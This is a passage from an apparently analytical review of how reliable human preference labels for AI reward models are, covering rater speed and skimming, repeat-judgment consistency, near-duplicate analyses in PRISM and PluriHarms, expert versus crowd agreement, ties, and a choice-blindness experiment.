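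| Text raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues | Earlier conversation and two answers | 79 seconds | 320 |
| Story raters, overall median | Two stories, about 1,070 words in all | 312 seconds | 1,250 |
| Fastest story rater, median | Two stories, about 1,070 words in all | 108 seconds | 430 |
| Raters in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues | A question, a source document and two long answers | 419 seconds | 1,680 |

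The last column is an upper limit because the times also include making the choice and, in some studies, answering further questions. Apart from the fastest story rater, nobody in the table was clearly going too fast to read the answers. But most of these figures are averages or medians for whole groups, so some individuals may still have rushed.

In the speech version, raters had to play each recording to the end before they could continue. They took 136 seconds per pair, nearly twice as long as the text raters. They agreed with one another somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. So requiring raters to play the whole answer didn't clearly improve agreement, though listening differs from reading in other ways and people can stop paying attention to a recording.

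The text raters also sped up more during the session than the listeners did. Broukhim and colleagues take the stable ratings as a sign of growing efficiency rather than falling effort. This is weak evidence, because it means only that the average score didn't drift. A rater who stopped reading halfway through the session could have kept giving the same average score.

Raters in MultiPref, a dataset of human preference labels with recorded judgment times, generally took longer over longer texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.47 between text length and judgment time for the median rater. The correlation doesn't show how much longer raters took. Doubling the length could double the time or add only a fifth to it, and the second would suggest that raters skipped a lot. Kaufmann and colleagues say raters may skim or skip parts of longer texts.

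In MultiPref, the time a rater took was a very weak sign of how strong a preference was. Researchers had hoped to use it that way, on the theory that people decide quickly when one answer is much better, but the correlation between a rater's speed and how far the raters agreed on the pair was only 0.08 for the median rater. A quick label could therefore come from an easy choice, a short text, a fast reader or someone who wasn't reading, and time alone does little to distinguish them.

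Raters who want to finish sooner also have few ways to save time other than reading less. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers judged how relevant web pages were to a search. They took more than 20 seconds on average to read a page, and reading took up most of their total time, so clicking faster would have saved them very little.

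### Efficient and careless skimming

Skimming saves time, and it is careless only when the unread part would have changed the rater's choice. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy and asks for a recipe. If one answer starts with peanut butter, a rater can safely reject it without reading the remaining 400 words. But if both answers start well and one adds peanut oil in the last step, a rater who stops after the first paragraph may pick the dangerous one. The mouse and gaze records could look the same in both cases.

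Even sensible skimming produces some wrong labels. If a rater stops reading once they are 90% sure which answer is better, and their confidence is well judged, then about one time in ten they will choose a different answer than they would have after reading both in full. These errors tend to favour answers with strong openings, just as the errors of a rater who always picks the longer answer favour length. A repeat test may miss both kinds of error.

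The fastest story rater shows how hard it is to classify a real person. This rater's median time was 108 seconds per pair, compared with 418 for the slowest rater. Reading a pair in 108 seconds would require almost 600 words a minute and leave no time for the six questions. The researchers kept the fast rater's labels because the person was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. They also found that leaving this rater out changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points, whereas leaving out some slower raters changed them by up to 4.1.

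The person's background is a reasonable explanation, but the other evidence is weak. A careless rater can also work at a steady pace, and a rater who flipped a coin would pass the check on the overall results. The seven raters together preferred one group of models 55.2% of the time, so removing a rater who chose at random would move that figure by only about 0.9 points. Removing the slower raters had more effect because they had stronger preferences in one direction or the other, which has nothing to do with how carefully they read.

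Pairs whose deciding flaw appears near the end of an answer would provide better evidence. A rater who read both answers quickly but completely would usually notice the flaw, while one who stopped halfway could not. De Langis and colleagues suggest a simpler measure: asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers. This would encourage raters to read to the end and show who had done so, but it would not show whether the extra reading had changed anyone's choice.

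## When the same rater sees the same answers again

Researchers can seldom tell from existing data whether a rater would make the same choice again. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the widely used preference datasets. Records of reading can't be used to check this either, because they cover only what raters did before choosing.

### Ten people after three days

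The 68% repeat agreement comes from a planned test on ordinary users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It converts into a care rate of 0.36 or 0.60.

The researchers wanted to know whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. They recruited participants through Prolific at $14 an hour and had them supply questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Participants rated pairs of answers to these questions, in which one answer drew on the person's profile and recent activities and the other did not. From 100 candidate pairs per person, software picked the 15 in which the remembered details changed the answer most, so the differences were not trivial. The raters also had more reason than most crowd workers to care about the answers, because the questions were their own.

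Three days later, ten participants judged some of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. For each of the 75 repeated pairs, they had originally rated one answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other.

| Original choice | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Range allowed by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
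| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

A simpler formula gives 79% as the top of the overall range. Both formulas treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but each person supplied seven or eight on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. If differences between people accounted for a tenth of the variation, the overall range would widen to roughly 54% to 80%.

This test is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though the idea is plausible. If strength made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the table would still arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers still cited the low consistency of the "slightly better" choices as their reason for training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" ones, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer. Anthropic had also discarded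 its raters' weakest preferences in 2022.

The discarded choices may have been more informative than 58.6% suggests. Raters could also answer "about the same", and did so in 18% of the study's judgments. Someone who ignored the answers but used each option as often as the raters did would pick the same side again only about 41% of the time, rather than 50%.

The tie option also makes the test stricter. A rater who preferred answer A on the first day and called the two answers about the same on the fourth day counts as inconsistent, just like one who switched to B. The published counts do not separate these outcomes. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) gives some idea of how much ties could matter. Five people judged the same 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer.

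If the same proportion held when one person judged a pair twice, about 15 of the 24 failures in the memory study would be ties and 9 would be reversals. The raters would then have stuck to their choice in 51 (85%) of the 60 pairs where they picked a side both times. This is only an illustration, because disagreements between people may not resemble one person's changes of mind. But the distinction matters for training, because only a reversal produces a label that contradicts the first one.

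*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the raters' own consistency of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed the raters' consistency, so the model may not be close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose each label has an independent 15% chance of going against the rater's stable preference. Two labels on the same pair then agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), while a model that always predicted the stable preference would match 85% of the labels. If raters instead guess on the same pairs every time and are consistent on the rest, the highest possible accuracy equals their consistency.

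The test cannot show why people changed their answers. Some of the study's questions were tied to a particular moment, such as when to work on a presentation due the next day, and a person's preference could have changed by the end of the week. Some people may have remembered their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were. The ten who came back may also have been more conscientious than those who did not.

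Seven or eight repeated items are far too few to judge any one rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person, but even 20 leave a lot of uncertainty. A rater who gives the same answer on 14 of 20 could have a true match rate anywhere from 48%, about what coin-flipping would produce, to 85%, which would be fairly steady.

### Similar items in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in data that other researchers had collected. Their first source was PRISM, a dataset built from conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

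The second source was the *PluriHarms* dataset, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to use similar requests instead.

To find near-duplicates, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then scored how similar two prompts' lists were, with identical texts scoring 1. They required a score of at least 0.90 in PRISM but accepted 0.70 in PluriHarms, where no two requests reached 0.90. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

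| Dataset | Near-duplicate pairs | Scores at least 15 points apart | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

These rates are poor estimates of how often raters contradict themselves. The problem is easiest to see in PluriHarms, where a language model wrote 11 versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Two requests on the same subject can therefore have similar wording but differ in harm by design.

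All 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of the pairs were requests for essentially the same thing. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first request was about how a named school records and shares grades, and the second was about what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Raters should score the second as more harmful, and on average they scored it 23 points higher.

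The counts in the paper's appendix imply that raters scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher in 106 comparisons. The appendix classes these as consistent, but they all meet the definition of inconsistency behind the 35.7%. So in at least 44% of the comparisons counted as inconsistent, the rater had noticed a real difference. The closer examination found strong inconsistency in 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%. In 47 of these, a rater scored equivalent requests more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, a rater scored the less harmful request at least 16 points higher.

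PRISM has a similar problem. Of its 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. Raters in PRISM see several answers to the same prompt so that they can score them differently. Different scores for different answers are therefore not a sign of inconsistency.

The paper's other PRISM figures are hard to reconcile with the 19.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own near-duplicates, and that the gap across all the pairs averaged 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs had gaps below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58 to produce that overall average, but the cases with identical answers from the same model averaged only 35. The appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same 0.90 threshold, with an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. The 56.4% probably comes from this much larger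 set, which may consist mostly of ordinary comparisons between different answers. It is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater.

A rater's scores can change without changing which reply they prefer. A person who scores a reply 87 and later 54 would choose it both times over another that they score 40. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is more demanding than a simple ranking and adds some noise to each person's scores. They chose it partly because it records how strongly people feel.

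### Identical replies that may have been side by side

In the strictest part of the PRISM analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases by cause. In each case, one person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt.

All 44 were in the sample because the scores disagreed, so we can't use them to estimate how often raters are inconsistent. If PRISM contains 88 such repeats, the rate is half, but if it contains 4,400, the rate is 1%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their design how common non-attitudes are.

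The researchers used the type of content to decide on the cause in each case, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They see support for their categories in how closely cause and content matched, but the match mostly reflects this rule. All 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and other pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 factual ones. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks were.

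They also describe the scores as coming from separate occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful. A participant's first message went to as many as four different models. After that, the participant saw two replies at a time from whichever model they had scored highest. The two replies came from separate runs with some randomness, but two runs can easily produce the same words when the user has only said thank you. Many of the 44 "repeats" were therefore probably two copies of a reply on the same screen.

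One published case fits this well. A person thanked the model for its advice, and the model replied that it was happy to have given useful tips on investing. The person gave this reply scores of both 100 and 50. The same model is unlikely to have written this sentence to the same person in two separate conversations.

Kirk and colleagues also found unusually many scores of exactly 50, which they attribute to people leaving the slider at its starting position. Someone who sees two identical replies might sensibly score one and leave the copy at 50. They would then appear to have contradicted themselves by as much as 50 points.

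Ghafouri and colleagues describe nine of the 44 cases, and a score of exactly 50 appears in four of them. In one of the four, their most striking example, one person scored the same greeting in reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. An untouched slider could explain the 50 but not the gap between 10 and 100.

Even when the repeats came from separate conversations, they were probably close together in time. Participants took an average of 70 minutes to complete the opening survey and up to six conversations. A repeat within the hour is a reasonable test of attention, but we can learn little from it about whether preferences last.

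### Whether inattention explains the harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the inattention explanation partly by noting that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had included three items telling raters to choose a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and removed the 8 people out of 108 who failed any of them. Any inconsistencies in the remaining data therefore had to come from raters who had passed, and there were no failing raters to compare them with.

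Three checks are enough to catch a rater who always clicks at random, since that rater would pass all three only about 1% of the time. They are much less effective against occasional lapses, as a rater who answered one request in five at random would have about a 60% chance of passing all three.

Other evidence from PluriHarms supports the reply better. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmless requests, such as how to tailor a résumé to a job, and raters gave them an average of 6.6. Random slider positions average about 50, so at most about 13% of these scores were random, even if every careful rater gave exactly 0.

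The three equivalent pairs allow a tighter estimate. One pair consists of two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and only 5% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. If raters answered 4% of requests at random, that would be enough to account for the whole 5%. About 8% of raters would have answered at least one of the two questions at random, and roughly two-thirds of that group would have given a random score more than 30 points from a careful score near zero.

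Random answers at the same rate would produce gaps of more than 30 points for perhaps 3% to 5% of raters on the other two pairs. The actual figures were 22% for the two questions about finding weaknesses in an app and 24% for the two reactor requests. Random clicking at a steady rate therefore explains only a small part of the inconsistency.

Skimming could explain more of the inconsistency. Anyone can see at a glance that a question about a banker's degree is harmless. But one of the app questions asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them", and a person who misses the last three words could easily take it for a request to help a hacker. Skimmers would then score the obvious requests consistently and the technical ones erratically, which is the pattern in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the link between inconsistency and wording as evidence against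 inattention, but skimming would create such a link too.

Time pressure seems an unlikely cause. The median session lasted 65 minutes and included 60 survey questions and 150 short requests. If the survey took ten minutes, raters had around 20 seconds per request. Lack of knowledge is more plausible, because few people can judge what manipulating a reactor's boron levels would do, however carefully they read the request.

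Judging by their average scores, the two technical pairs seem to have produced large gaps for different reasons. The app questions averaged 48 and 49, so raters who scored one much higher were balanced by others who scored it much lower. Noise, skimming or uncertainty could all do this. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so raters tended to score the same one higher. Random answers would have pulled both averages towards 50 and could not have separated them by 15 points.

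Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the reactor gap to surface wording, but raters may have thought one request was worse. One asked for steps to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher had judged the two equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested rewordings in a survey of 15 new people. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points, which is too few people to settle the question.

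### Lenient raters who look inconsistent

The less consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters equally would bias a reward model.

The measure of inconsistency behind this result is not a repeat test. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

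inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But requests within a theme can range from mild to severe, and a careful rater should score them differently.

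Lenient raters can get a high ratio for this reason alone. Imagine two people who would repeat every score exactly if asked again. Both give 0 to the harmless requests that make up half the list. The other half consists of groups of five requests like these:

| Rater | Scores for five requests about weapons, from mild to severe | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 0.01 |
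| Lenient | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.8 |

The strict rater's scores bunch at the top of the scale, while the lenient rater uses most of it. Dividing by each person's overall variance doesn't remove the difference. The lenient rater has a lower average harm score and looks far less consistent, although neither has changed their mind.

This only works if the themes contain mainly requests that strict raters score near the top of the scale. In themes of mostly mild requests, the lenient rater's scores would bunch near 0 and the effect would reverse. Li and colleagues chose mostly requests of intermediate harm, so the size and direction of the effect depend on which themes had enough requests to be counted. The example therefore shows only that leniency could have produced the correlation.

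Some evidence suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the requests. In an analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio, and differences between raters for only 11%. Raters' age, education, politics and personality barely predicted the ratio. The researchers conclude that a few bad raters can't explain the inconsistency. But if the ratio mainly reflects how varied a theme's requests are, it would miss most differences between raters anyway.

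Carelessness could produce the same correlation, because random scores give both a ratio near 1 and an average near 50. Scores on the plainly harmless requests could help distinguish carelessness from leniency, because only careless raters would score those requests too high.

The study's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

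Only the first of these comparisons filters out inconsistent raters, and it reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 requests, or 11.3%. The two comparisons together give 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Keeping a random half of the raters would also reverse some verdicts by chance. About six would change if the share of raters who called a request harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the dataset, and more would change if many requests split the raters nearly in half. The remaining reversals are what one would expect from removing raters whose scores average 13 points lower, whether they were careless or lenient.

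## Whether trained and expert raters are more consistent

Some raters with more training, time or commitment agree with one another more often and contradict themselves less, as they would if low effort caused most inconsistent labels. But how well they agree depends heavily on what they are judging and how different the answers are.

### Contractors and researchers in 2022

OpenAI's project allows a rough comparison of screened and unscreened raters. OpenAI screened the contractors whose labels trained its reward models. It also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening them, to see whether its models pleased people who had supplied no training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) and the unscreened raters 77.3% (±1.3 points), so the gap is probably not due to chance.

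There is no sign in these figures that screening raised agreement, but that doesn't mean it made raters worse. OpenAI wanted people who were good at spotting harmful content and sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and such people may notice more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged different mixes of answers. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed about 73% of the time, plus or minus four points. Their agreement was no higher than the contractors', though they presumably had good reason to judge carefully.

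The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers looks worse, but another result from Bai and colleagues helps explain it. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. We would expect this if random errors in individual labels partly cancelled out when the model learned from many of them. One worker's unusual tastes would also cancel out, so the result need not reflect carelessness. The difference was also small enough to be chance in a sample of about 320 comparisons.

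### Four students with unlimited time

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tried to eliminate low-effort rating. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about language research and committed to rating thoughtfully. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They judged answers to broad questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

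The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was close to zero for most qualities:

| Models compared | Average kappa over the five qualities | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

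The overall average is 0.06. With two equally popular options, that would mean agreeing about 53% of the time.

Low effort is unlikely to explain this. In the coin-flip model, two raters agree beyond chance only when both are paying attention, so their kappa is η² times the kappa of their careful judgments. OpenAI's contractors reached a kappa of about 0.45. If the students' careful judgments agreed that well, their care rate η would have to be 0.36 to bring kappa down to 0.06, meaning they guessed on nearly two-thirds of the answers. That seems very unlikely for committed students with no deadline.

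Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly every verdict is the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 86% of 908 comments, yet kappa was only 0.28. Judging by these figures, the scientists called about 89% of the comments correct, and two people who did so at random would agree 80% of the time. The students' kappas could be low for the same reason if one model won almost every comparison. But that was most likely for GPT-3.5 against the much stronger GPT-4o, and that pair had the highest average kappa in the table.

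A developer who saw only the labels might well have dismissed the students as careless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing raters who disagree with others may not work for open-ended questions, because it can't separate bad labels from honest disagreement. Their test was small, and raters scored separate qualities instead of choosing the better answer. It shows that careful people can disagree this much, but it is little evidence of how careful crowd workers are.

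### Professional writers and general readers

Training made a large difference when people judged literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had readers compare pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, both imitating the same well-known author. One excerpt was by a writer with a master's degree in creative writing, and the other was by a language model. Readers chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 trained readers had also written the human excerpts, but nobody judged their own. The other 516 readers were college-educated people from Prolific.

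| How the researchers prepared the model | Question | Trained writers' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | Style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Instructions and examples only | Quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Further training on the author's books | Style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Further training on the author's books | Quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The general readers' choices limit how much of their low agreement random clicking can explain. When the model had trained on the author's books, they picked its excerpt for style about 80% of the time. Random clicks would have gone to the human excerpt half the time, so at most 40% of these choices were random, and the readers' care rate was at least 0.6. If they were equally careful when the model had only instructions and examples, the kappa of their careful style judgments was at most 0.10/0.6², or 0.28. That is about half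 the trained writers' 0.58, so random clicking explains only part of the gap. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a skimmer could consistently favour smoother prose.

The trained writers may have agreed because they had learned the same standards, and perhaps because they could recognize AI prose. When the model had only instructions and examples, they tended to reject excerpts that detection software identified as machine-written. Further training removed most signs of AI writing, and the software flagged only 3% of the model's excerpts. But the writers' agreement about quality rose, so they weren't relying only on recognizing AI prose.

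*What Users Cannot See* (2026) also compares expert and ordinary raters, in this case on emotional support from chatbots. Two experts rated 60 replies on how far they soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view, and their kappas with each other were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40. Ordinary people's average ratings matched the experts' average less well than the experts matched each other on soothing (0.53) and reframing (0.51), and about equally well on endorsing (0.41). Averaging removes much of the random error from individual raters, so the lower figures probably reflect a different standard more than carelessness. The experts' 0.80 is uncertain, with a range of 0.58 to 0.90, because they rated only 60 replies.

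### Why nine raters gave almost identical scores

Some groups of raters agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939.

The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Models this small often produce obvious nonsense alongside some acceptable answers, and people can easily agree on which is which. Such a wide spread in quality raises the correlation between raters, even if their errors stay the same size. If the answers' true quality had a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.967 would mean that each rater's scores contained errors of about 5.5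 points. If the same raters scored better answers whose quality varied by only 5 points, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to 0.45.

The effect on preference pairs would be just as large. If scores follow a bell curve and raters choose the answer they scored higher, two raters would agree on about 92% of random pairs from the first set and 65% from the second. The second figure is close to Anthropic's 63%, even though the raters in this example are equally careful with both sets. High agreement on weak answers is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would perform on two good ones.

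Too little variation in what experts rate can also lower their agreement. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of one AI counselling another. Reliability is close to 1 when differences between scores reflect real differences between transcripts, and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. A single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on most measures, but only 0.03 for how the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing, partly because the simulated clients were so compliant that they rarely made any.

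Averages over many experts are much steadier. By the standard formula, averaging eight to ten raters who each have a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 gives a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78. Rankings of whole systems can be steadier still. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes between AI-written research ideas. Repeatedly dropping half the votes at random hardly changed the ranking of the models, which had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Individual disagreements mostly averaged out, but any single vote may still be unreliable, and the ranking could still reflect a bias that all the researchers shared.

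### Disagreements about whether there is a winner

Much of the disagreement between raters comes from ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, for example, five people compared answers from six models, most of them released in 2026. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. But when two raters both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if both sides are equally popular. The researchers had first excluded a sixth rater for agreeing too little with the others, which made the remaining five look more consistent.

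The same gap appears in a 2023 study of AI judges by Zheng and colleagues, where people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% when they did not, according to *MindTailor* (2026). In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, with a range of 30% to 58%. That study also allowed ties, so choosing at random among the three options would produce about 33% agreement.

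Agreement rates depend on the options raters are given as well as on the raters themselves, because without a tie option, careful raters have to choose between answers they consider equal.

### Experts judging the same answer twice

Very few tests, if any, have had experts judge the same preference pair twice. The closest evidence comes from two small tests in which experts gave scores instead of choosing between answers.

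Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, hired six physicians through Upwork at $25 an hour to rate answers to real patients' questions. Physicians had written some of the answers and language models the others. At the end of the study, each rater judged six answers from the beginning again. The researchers reduced the scores to three levels (agree, neutral and disagree) and counted how often each physician gave the same score:

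| Statement about the whole answer | Physician gave the same score again | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with current medical knowledge | 97.2% | 0.74 |
| It addresses the question | 86.1% | 0.71 |
| It explains the risks | 47.2% | 0.24 |

Each percentage comes from only 36 repeated judgments, so the true figure for risks could be from about 32% to 63%. The 97.2% is also weaker evidence of careful rating than it seems, because the physicians rated nearly all the language models' answers as correct, and someone who clicked "agree" every time would score 100%.

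The result for risks is more informative. On a three-level scale, the kappa of 0.24 used here corresponds to about 49% agreement between different physicians, so they matched their own earlier scores about as often as they matched each other's. They would have matched themselves more often if each had applied a firm personal standard for what an answer should warn about.

Haste is an unlikely explanation, because the physicians spent an average of four minutes on each whole answer, and most answers were probably 80 to 130 words long. But to judge the risks, they had to think of warnings the answer had left out, and they could easily have thought of different ones each time. When the physicians judged one sentence at a time, their repeat agreement rose to 66.7% on risks but fell to 86.4% on correctness and 63.9% on relevance. Bologna and colleagues consider the repeat sample too small to support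 recommendations.

Other medical studies also found high agreement, particularly about facts. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists scored 180 model answers and gave the same score at least 86% of the time on each of the six qualities they judged. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers about mouth cancer. The reliability of their average rating was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.74 for clarity. The equivalents for one reviewer are about 0.89 and 0.48, so individual reviewers were much less reliable on clarity than on accuracy.

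The second repeat test involved business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), specialists in language technology and IT scored some proposals again after about three months. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper does not give the number of scores, but these percentages could come from as few as eight.

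None of the experts' scores changed by more than one point, so their opinions stayed roughly the same. A one-point change could still reverse a preference between two similar proposals. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% repeat agreement among ordinary users, but those users chose between answers instead of giving scores, and they waited only three days. The two results can't be compared directly, so we don't know whether experts would repeat their choices more often than ordinary users.

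### Looking for reasons in the answers

Some researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement in the answers themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two large datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted what might have divided the raters. A pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

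| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. Their examples make this plausible. When asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and sensible people could prefer either response.

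But the method could hardly have detected carelessness, because the list has no category for a rater who didn't read the answers, and "errors" means mistakes by the model. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, so a random click on the gift question would still have counted as a disagreement about length. Many pairs that raters agree on also differ in length or format, so the percentages would mean more if the researchers had examined those pairs in the same way.

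The share of disputed pairs doesn't rule out carelessness either. Suppose four raters would all prefer the same answer after careful reading, but each guesses on 23% of pairs. Each would give the wrong label about 11.5% of the time, and all four would agree on 61% of pairs. The other 39% would be disputed, the same share as in MultiPref, even though the raters' tastes didn't differ. This is only an illustration, since MultiPref also allowed ties and slight preferences.

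*Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses a broader scheme that includes raters' errors, preferences and backgrounds, as well as unclear tasks and ambiguous material. It also separates systematic from random variation. Repeat tests could help separate the two for the disputed pairs.

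## Experiments that change what the rater sees

A repeat test keeps the answers the same and checks whether the rater chooses differently. Researchers can also change one thing about the task, such as an answer's tone or the order of the two answers, and see how this affects the choices. Such a change would not affect raters who clicked at random, so if the choices shift, raters must have been responding to something, although it may be something the developer never meant them to judge.

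### Swapping the answer after the choice

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly switched the chosen face for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened. In the other cases they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

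Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to preference labelling. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's 2022 collection. They read the conversation, saw both answers side by side and clicked on the better one. On half of the trials, they were then asked to explain their choice in writing on a new page, which showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The heading was true on six of these ten trials, but on the other four the page showed the answer that the participant had rejected.

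Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

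That example is less typical than the 91% suggests. Wu had language models sort the written reasons by content and then checked the results by hand:

| Content of the written reason | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the rejected answer now on the page | 42 | 21% |
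| Only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

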